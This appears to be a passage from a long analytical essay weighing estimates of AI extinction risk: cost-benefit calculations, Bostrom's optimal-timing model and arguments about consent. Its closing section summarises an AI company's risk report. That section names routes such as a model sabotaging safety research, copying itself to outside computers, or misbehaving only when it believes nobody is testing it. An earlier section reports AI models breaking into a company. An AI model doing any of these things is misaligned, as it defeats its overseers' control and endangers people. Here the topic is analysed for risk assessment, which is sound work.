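Hubinger gave his figure in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Coxon said AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior staff were generally more worried. These statements are useful evidence of what AI developers believe, and someone deciding how far to trust the companies could reasonably use them, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

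News reports disagreed about what the 10% was a probability of. Axios described it as Hubinger's odds of human extinction within a decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported it as the chance without proper safeguards and added that Hubinger considered current risks low. If the figure assumes that proper safeguards are missing, the overall chance of extinction could be well below 10%.

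Other people's figures soon appeared beside his. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, but warned that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Amodei's figure was for a catastrophic outcome, which need not kill everyone. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, borrowed his title from Marks and asked which outcomes are similarly bad to extinction.

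Axios explained that people inside AI companies may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people would hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that a new aircraft design ends in disaster. If researchers do use the number that way, they are misusing it, because not knowing whether something will happen is no reason to think it fairly likely. titotal gives the example of someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of modesty, puts the chance of a supereruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is 700 times too high.

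Some who joined the argument gave no numbers. Paul Christiano, a former US government AI safety official who joined OpenAI's board that week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Readers can't tell from this whether he thinks the risk is higher or lower than Hubinger does. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That implies a probability close to zero, and nobody has a reference class or a tested theory for that number either.

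The probabilities did little to help anyone choose a policy. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not explained what people should do about the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, while Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Neither position follows from a 10% or a 1% chance of extinction without an estimate of what the policy would change.

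Amodei gave more specific reasons for slowing development. In an essay published on 12 September, he cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. ABC News quotes his worry that within 6–12 months a swarm of such agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, with damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. This is also a guess, but security researchers can test what such agents can do, and by September 2027 they should know whether he was roughly right.

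## What it is worth paying to reduce extinction risk

Turning a probability of extinction into a budget requires putting a price on risk. Stanford economist Charles Jones did this for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), and his answer averaged slightly over 8% of national income a year. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the government's ordinary rules for cost-benefit analysis and reach a smaller but still very large figure. Both calculations start from the value of a statistical life.

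### How agencies price a risk of death

Economists derive a VSL from wages or from surveys. Suppose a dangerous job pays $1,400 a year more than a similar safe one, and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Among 10,000 such workers, one more dies in an average year, and together they receive:

$1,400 × 10,000 = $14 million

Real studies compare many jobs and try to separate the pay for danger from the pay for skill or bad hours. Their estimate is too low if workers underestimate the danger, or if dangerous jobs attract people who mind danger less.

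In surveys, people state directly what they would pay for a small cut in their risk. Surveys can cover any risk, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they state. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones on surveys.

Jones's round figure of $10 million for the value of a statistical life is on the low side today. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. The Department of Transportation has raised its figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 to keep up with prices and incomes, as its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* shows. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*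 recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis, whatever the age or income of the people at risk.

### What the EPA changed in 2026

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Its guidance page, updated later that month, still recommended using the value of a statistical life (VSL). But according to Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, preventing deaths from those two pollutants has accounted for most of the benefits of all federal regulation for decades.

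EPA's (2026) economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines estimates that the rule's stricter parts will cost $19.4 million and its looser parts will save $53.2–106 million. For health, it gives tons of pollution but no dollar value. EPA explained this decision by saying that its earlier figures had often given the public "a false sense of precision".

Hubbell and Krupnick object that costs are uncertain too, and that the EPA gave that uncertainty only six lines. They add that for decades the agency had published ranges for health benefits. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the software for those ranges, so he is defending his own work, but he is right that the agency now treats costs and benefits differently even though both are uncertain.

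The EPA answered, in The Republic, that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". But an unpriced death counts as zero in a cost-benefit total. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November by Resources for the Future, where Hubbell and Krupnick work, examines the EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants and estimates that the health losses are worth more than double the savings the EPA claimed. Including those losses, even at half the price, makes the repeal look like a net loss instead of a net gain. An agency that doubts its price for a death can do that kind of break-even calculation instead of dropping the deaths from the total.

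### Jones's calculation

Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and values a life at $10 million:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person

US output per head is about $85,000 a year, so removing the risk would be worth more than a year's output. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment by giving up roughly 5–10% of their income each year. This estimate counts only people alive now, and placing any value on future generations would raise it.

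The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes, so Jones built a model with five main parameters.

| Parameter | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
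| Value of a life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the main parameter values, the model's best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. To allow for uncertainty, Jones solved the model 10 million times, each time drawing every parameter at random from its range, with all values in the range equally likely. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1% of them. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

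The runs in which the best amount to spend is zero have a small risk, a risk that spending barely reduces, or both. With the other inputs at their main values, the best amount falls to zero if the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable part. The value of a life matters less. Halving it to $5 million still leaves the best amount at 8.3% of GDP.

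The result also depends on the range assumed for the chance of extinction. When Jones raised the upper limit from 2% to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which optimal spending was zero fell to 12.8%.

### A mistake in the cost

Jones's main result fails a simple check. Giving up 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. By his own figures, this lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth:

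0.33% × $10 million = $33,000 a person

The programme therefore costs about four times as much as the lives it saves are worth.

The cause appears to be a mismatch in the units of time. In the model, people who give up a share of their income for ten years get ten years' worth of safety. The equation compares that safety with only one year's lost consumption, which is a tenth of the cost. Jones's opening calculation doesn't have this problem, because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years.

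Counting the whole cost reverses the result. At the main values, spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would remove a quarter of the 1% risk, which is worth $25,000 a person. The first dollars spent return more than the average, but still only about 40 cents each. The best amount to spend is therefore zero unless the chance of extinction exceeds about 2.4%, which is above the top of Jones's range. In a rough calculation with his other ranges, the best amount is zero in about 85% of cases instead of 33%, and the average is below 1% of GDP.

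Spending on AI safety could still be an excellent investment, because the parameter behind this result is a guess. Jones assumes that spending a full year of US output would eliminate only half of the removable risk. He also assumes that returns decline smoothly from the first dollar, which rules out the possibility that a few cheap measures achieve a great deal. If such measures exist, the best amount to spend is more than zero, though it could be far below 8% of GDP.

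### The case from ordinary cost-benefit rules

Shulman and Thornley ask whether particular measures would pass the tests that the US government applies to road safety or clean air. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

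The measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

330 million × 0.055% = 181,500 expected lives

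181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The $7 million was the bottom of DOT's range in 2021. The last step discounts the benefit for ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate that agencies had to use. The discounted benefit is still more than 1.5 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved for Americans would go to people alive in 2025, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

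All the prices in this calculation make its conclusion harder to reach. With DOT's main value for 2021, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be about $1.6 trillion. The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that all fit today's evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is closer to the truth. They may be right, but they cite no measurement of what the package would do. The package breaks even at 0.062 points, so its costs exceed its benefits if the true effect is less than about three fifths of the one they assume.

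Their argument also supports spending much more on biology than on AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. The pandemic measures have better evidence behind them. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures cost. This calculation rests partly on an observed frequency and doesn't require an estimate of the chance that billions of people die.

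The AI measures pass instead because they cost so little. At the same prices, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Spending at 1% of GDP, the level supported in most runs of Jones's model, would use up $10 billion in under two weeks.

### Large and shared risks

The EPA warns that a VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Its regulations typically lower each person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones applies the VSL to a 1% risk that arrives all at once, which is at least ten times larger.

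Scaling up from small risks can overstate what people would pay, because they run out of money. Someone who accepts $1,400 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death does not have $14 million to spend on avoiding certain death. The same limit applies to a whole country. At $10 million each, 330 million lives come to $3,300 trillion, more than 100 times what the United States produces in a year. Jones's model accounts for this in part, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

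The value of a statistical life, when estimated from wages, can also understate what people would pay. A person who will probably die soon has little reason to save, and may give up nearly everything for a better chance of survival. The extra wage for a risky job covers only the worker's own death, whereas extinction would also kill the worker's children and friends. The EPA notes that many people say they would pay more for a policy that also protects others. In 2010 it proposed valuing deaths from cancer more highly than accidental deaths, partly because of the long illness and the dread. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to deaths from a nuclear winter or an engineered plague.

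Nobody has wage data on jobs that put everyone at risk, so it is hard to tell which error is larger. The convention is most reliable when each person's risk changes only slightly. Shulman and Thornley's change of 0.055 percentage points is about 1 in 1,800, which is within the EPA's range even if the whole change occurs in one year. Their calculation therefore extrapolates the VSL less than Jones's $100,000 figure does, although the catastrophe they describe is almost as large.

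### Income, age and discounting

HHS assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, so a country with a fifth of American income would use about $2.8 million. The figure is lower because people with less money can give up less of it, not because their deaths matter less. Jones's result as a share of income would be the same in both countries, but the dollar total for a worldwide disaster depends heavily on whose income is used to set the VSL.

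The value placed on preventing a death can also depend on age. HHS calculates that a 40-year-old has 40.7 years left, or 23.1 when future years are discounted at 3%. Dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives $611,000 per year of life, so someone with ten discounted years left would count for $6.1 million. Adjusting for age makes little difference for extinction, which would kill people of every age, but a lot for a disease that mostly kills the old. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) advises agencies to test the effect of this adjustment when a rule mainly affects the very young or the very old.

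Regulators disagree about how to value children's lives. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued the lives of people under 18 at twice those of adults, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission withdrew that guidance in February 2026, partly because it appeared to be "improperly inflating benefits" (CPSC 2026).

The two bioterrorism estimates show how much these choices matter. Luca Righetti's scenario has 12,000 extra deaths a year, while Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models is 100,000.

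| Value per death | Where it comes from | 12,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Greenblatt's low value | $12 billion | $100 billion |
| $3 million | Righetti's worldwide value | $36 billion | $300 billion |
| $6.1 million | HHS, victims with ten discounted years left | $73 billion | $610 billion |
| $8.75 million | Righetti's main value | $105 billion | $875 billion |
| $14.1 million | HHS central value for 2026 | $169 billion | $1.41 trillion |

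The choice of price alone changes either total by a factor of 14, more than the eightfold difference between the death counts. Anyone who publishes such a total should therefore also give the number of deaths.

Shulman and Thornley's verdict also depends on some of these choices. When they value a year of healthy life at $100,000, the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a figure American researchers often quote for medical treatments, the benefit would be $206 billion, less than the package as a whole costs. HHS uses $726,000, so by the government's own figure the benefit is still comfortably above the cost.

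The discount rate matters more the further away the danger is. If the package prevented deaths 30 years from now instead of ten, the $1.27 trillion would shrink to $167 billion at 7% a year, well below the cost. At 3% it would be $523 billion, still more than the cost.

### What a programme has to achieve

Removing a 1% risk of death may be worth $100,000 a person, but a government can only fund programmes that might lower the risk. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of halving the risk, and no effect otherwise, removes a twentieth of it on average, so it would be worth $5,000 a person.

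Jones suggests that a large effort against AI risk could be justified by comparison with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. But the comparison leaves out the benefit of that sacrifice, which is the number of further deaths it prevented. The 1.3 million Americans who died did so despite the sacrifice, so their deaths show how much risk remained. Jones himself says there is little sense that 4% was the best amount.

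The two calculations also rely on different estimates of what money can achieve. At Jones's main parameter values, spending $400 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points, saving around 15,000 American lives in expectation at $27 million each. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to save 181,500, at $2.2 million each, or $4.3 million after discounting at 7%. HHS values a life at between $6.6 million and $21.5 million, so Jones's programme would cost more than its benefits are worth anywhere in that range, while Shulman and Thornley's would cost less. Part of the gap arises because Shulman and Thornley's package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but both estimates of effectiveness are based on judgement.

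Calculating the break-even point makes it easier to see what evidence is missing. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs $850 per American. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers each American's chance of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade, the spending would break even by removing less than a hundredth of that risk. The median superforecaster put the chance at 0.38% by 2100, which is about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly. The spending would then have to remove about a sixth of the decade's risk.

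A much smaller reduction in risk would justify much smaller sums. The National Science Foundation's $20 million in grants for AI safety research, which Shulman and Thornley call a promising step, would break even by saving two lives in expectation, or cutting each American's risk of death by 1 in 165 million. No study could detect an effect that small, but it takes little optimism to believe the grants would have one. Justifying $310 billion a year would require a list of what the money would buy and reasons to expect each item to work.

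## Deaths from delay: the case for moving faster

Spending on safety costs money, but slowing AI down could also cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would end such deaths as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then cost 60 million lives, which as a share of everyone alive is:

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.73%

By this estimate, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.73 percentage points. The comparison doesn't require a value of a statistical life, because both sides are measured in deaths. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training its next model. If a delay of that length held back the whole field, it would need to lower the chance by about 0.08 points to break even.

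How much of the risk a delay must remove to be justified depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction is 10%, a year's delay has to remove about 7% of that risk. If the chance is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure in the 2022 tournament, a year's delay is not justified even if it removes the whole risk. Delay loses fewer expected lives when the risk is very high, because an AI that kills everyone would not have saved the people who die during the delay. With a 50% risk, a year's delay loses 30 million expected lives instead of 60 million.

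### Bostrom's surgery comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery, whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation will probably die within months. Waiting is dangerous for humanity too, since about 170,000 people die every day.

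Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. This choice is striking because he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if it made extinction less likely.

His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

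(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The 97% depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting is usually better than either option, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's second model finds the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. The table shows some of his results. In it, a 10% yearly fall in risk means a 20% risk becomes 18% after a year.

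| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait, all years counting equally | With future years discounted at 3% | With the discount, and life afterwards twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |
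| 95% | 0% | None | Never launch | Never launch |

A low initial risk favours speed, as does safety progress that is either so slow that waiting achieves little or so fast that the work is soon done. Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Discounting usually favours waiting, since most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. A better life after launch favours speed. Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, which lengthens most waits somewhat.

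The best launch date can still be very dangerous. In the fourth row, with all years counting equally, the risk has fallen only from 50% to 19% when the wait ends, and a 19% risk means about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

### A death rate that is too high

The model's death rate before launch is 2.5% a year, which is one divided by the 40 years the average person has left. At that rate, 205 million of today's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The two differ because real death rates start low and rise with age, so people can have 40 years left on average even though fewer than 1% die this year.

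This simplification makes delay look more than three times as harmful as it initially is. If all years count equally, putting 0.73% into Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait in the second row from eight months to almost 12 years. That is a little too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. In the last column of the same row, the change turns an immediate launch into a wait of about two and a half years. The effect is smaller there because much of the reason to hurry is to start the better life sooner.

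### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's later models separate the time needed to develop superintelligence from any pause before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In one scenario, the system is ready now and would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if released immediately. Safety work lowers that risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 26%.

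On the simple count of deaths, the pause should continue. With the risk at 26%, another year of progress at 5% would lower it by 1.3 percentage points, and a reduction of only about 0.5 points is enough to break even. The pause would last 6.3 years, until progress slowed to 2% a year, and would end with a risk of about 20%.

The same assumption about safety research can make it worthwhile to develop the system sooner. Bostrom considers cases where superintelligence would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20% or 50%. He finds it would be best to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on researchers learning much more from the finished system than from earlier ones, and on developers pausing once they have it.

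He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a launch date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

A real pause could go worse than a modelled one. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, such as driving the work to less careful developers, or letting computing power build up so that AI advances more suddenly when the pause ends. A short pause might also turn into a permanent ban. He thinks the safest pause is one where a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

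### How far the break-even value moves

The 0.73-point figure is based on the assumptions that AI would end all deaths, that nothing else would, and that only people alive today count. Changing these assumptions substantially changes the break-even value.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a year's delay | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths at once | 60 million | 8.2 billion | 0.73 points |
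| Medicine halves deaths without advanced AI | 30 million | 8.2 billion | 0.37 points |
| AI averts only a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.073 points |
| Medicine halves deaths and AI averts a tenth of the rest | 3 million | 8.2 billion | 0.037 points |
| People born in the next century also count | 60 million | 21 billion | 0.28 points |
| 10 quadrillion future people also count | 60 million | 10 quadrillion | 0.0000006 points |

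If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, delaying it by a year can save more lives than it loses even at the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38%, provided the delay removes about a fifth of that risk. Under the same assumption, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's now-or-never model falls from 97% to 10%.

Bostrom accepts that better medicine would weaken the case for haste. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them about as much as a delay of less than ten years would now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results are best read as applying to a world without one.

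The table's row for the next century assumes 130 million births a year, roughly today's rate. The 10 quadrillion is an older estimate by Bostrom of how many people could yet live on Earth. Counting that many people makes almost any delay worthwhile, but only if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war total about 0.08% a year. If those catastrophes would end humanity and advanced AI would prevent them all, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people we count. That is over 100,000 times the figure in the last row. Binder (2021) weighed AI against such background dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

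Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can change the best date, because a longer wait sometimes shortens the average remaining life of people alive today by fairly little. In Bostrom's model, if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 lowers that average from about 910 years to 813, but it also lowers the chance of extinction from 19% to 6%. Someone who would give up a tenth of an extremely long life to make humanity more likely to survive should prefer the longer wait.

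### What life-years leave out

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection in a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that people want things that a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed, but replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He said that the desire for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis of extinction that he had postponed.

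That last answer concedes a lot, because many people alive today would mind if humanity died out, and a calculation that leaves this out doesn't fully describe even their own interests. Another commenter pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. If people in 1800 had been offered a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, under the now-or-never rule they should have accepted, and probably nobody alive today would have been born.

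A third commenter defended Bostrom's approach, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and that falling birth rates suggest they give little priority to distant descendants. This is a fair point against giving 10 quadrillion future people full weight, but it does not show that people give them no weight, and in the 20-year example a small weight is enough.

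### Who may accept the gamble

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström adds that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman asked few or none of the world's eight billion people before releasing OpenAI's models.

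The example doesn't separate consent from expected value. A 1% chance of losing 40 years of life is an average loss of about 146 days per person, so jumping to save five minutes would be a bad choice even if nobody's permission mattered. For a better test, suppose one passenger will die unless they reach hospital quickly, so that the jump would save more lives than it takes on average. Many people would still think it wrong for the driver to jump without asking the others. That judgement supports Häggström's view that a good expected outcome does not by itself entitle someone to impose a deadly risk on others.

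Bostrom's surgery comparison has the same gap, since a surgeon needs the patient's agreement. When Kulveit raised this, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis can inform decisions about AI regardless of who should make them. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result.

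In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity because he recognises that almost no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

People who die during a delay haven't agreed to it either. One could answer that disease kills them, not the delay, and that failing to rescue someone is less bad than killing them. This answer is weaker if a government forbids others to develop a cure, because the government is then preventing a rescue. A majority vote would not remove the conflict, because people with different life expectancies have reason to accept different risks. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. On life expectancy alone, someone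 with five years left should accept up to an 80% risk of immediate death, and someone with 60 years left only 25%. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours speed.

Accepting the risk from one AI model also does not mean accepting the same risk from each later one. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI because AI might help with the many other threats to humanity. That 2% makes sense only as a limit on the total risk, because if every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

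### A hedged paper and its readers

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Kulveit expected people to cite it as general support for acceleration anyway, and to fall back on the narrow calculation when challenged. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and dreads policymakers using the paper. Bostrom told Kulveit it was plausible that people would quote the paper that way, as with much of his other writing, but that this person-affecting view might be one part of a sounder ethics and was worth working out.

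There are reasons to share the worry. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting view but omits the sentence about policy prescriptions. The abstract ends with a warning about badly implemented pauses. The claim also differs in strength between versions. In the forum text, it is "plausible" that people can expect to live longer if someone builds superintelligence reasonably soon, while in the working paper this is "clear", which holds only if one accepts the assumptions about what AI would do for medicine.

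### Equal scrutiny for delay estimates

Critics have examined Bostrom's ethics more closely than his forecasts. Häggström grants that the prospects for greatly extending life with a safe superintelligence "do look excellent". Kulveit calls the calculation technically correct but rejects its moral assumptions. Neither disputes the 2.5% death rate in these replies, although correcting it can lengthen the optimal delay by years.

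The claim that AI would end most deaths is no better supported than an estimated probability of extinction, because neither has the past cases, tested theory or forecasting record that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. The 60 million figure is a reliable count of deaths, but the number of those people AI would save is a separate guess. Altman's 1,500 a week similarly counted users who die by suicide.

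The same standard applies to critics who want AI slowed down. Häggström wants AI developers to prove that the risk is small, and he himself judges the current risk to be in double-digit percentages. He also guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Anyone who uses the 0.73 points to argue for delay still has to show that a year's delay would lower the risk by more than that.

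The estimate of deaths from delay depends little on how long new treatments take to reach patients. Even if trials and rollout took ten years after the launch of superintelligence, the deaths it could prevent would still end a year later if the launch were delayed by a year. The estimate depends far more on the share of deaths that AI could eventually prevent. Researchers can begin to measure that share by tracking how much medicines developed with today's AI lower death rates. Good results would make the hope of long lives more credible, but they would also weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence, because fewer people would die while humanity waited for it.

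## A company's own expected-harm argument

Anthropic, which announced the six-week training delay, also assesses the harm that its own models might do. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff can use. The most formal part of the report deals with misalignment. Anthropic calls a model misaligned when something in its processing influences its output and would strike a reasonable person who fully understood it as unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

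Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment after its own countermeasures. The bioterrorism estimates by Greenblatt and Righetti are also of expected harm, but Anthropic describes the factors with words such as "low" instead of numbers.

### The formula and its parts

Anthropic divides misalignment into classes, splits the harm from each class into three factors, and adds up the results:

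expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think its models already have. The other two classes, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, are unknown. Pervasive misalignment would show up across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing ought to expose it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic calls misalignment severe if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, or copying itself to outside computers and running there on its own.

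| Misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Would Anthropic mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low (one rating for probability and harm together) | Low (same rating) | Likely |

Anthropic does not rate the harm from pervasive misalignment in any of its eight claims, though that harm could be the largest factor. Its argument relies on a very low probability and some mitigation to keep the expected harm small. To address what the three classes leave out, Anthropic also claims that the eight routes cover the threat well enough and that deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk.

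Laying out the argument this way helps readers identify which claims they dispute. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the claims one by one. He accepts that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely on Anthropic's definitions, but not that ruling out eight routes rules out everything else. He also finds the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment less reassuring than Anthropic does, because a model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

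### One assumption behind several factors

Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. This claim isn't a factor in the formula, but several other claims depend on it because they treat the absence of such signs as evidence that misalignment is rare, or that staff would catch it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of these claims would fail if the first were false.

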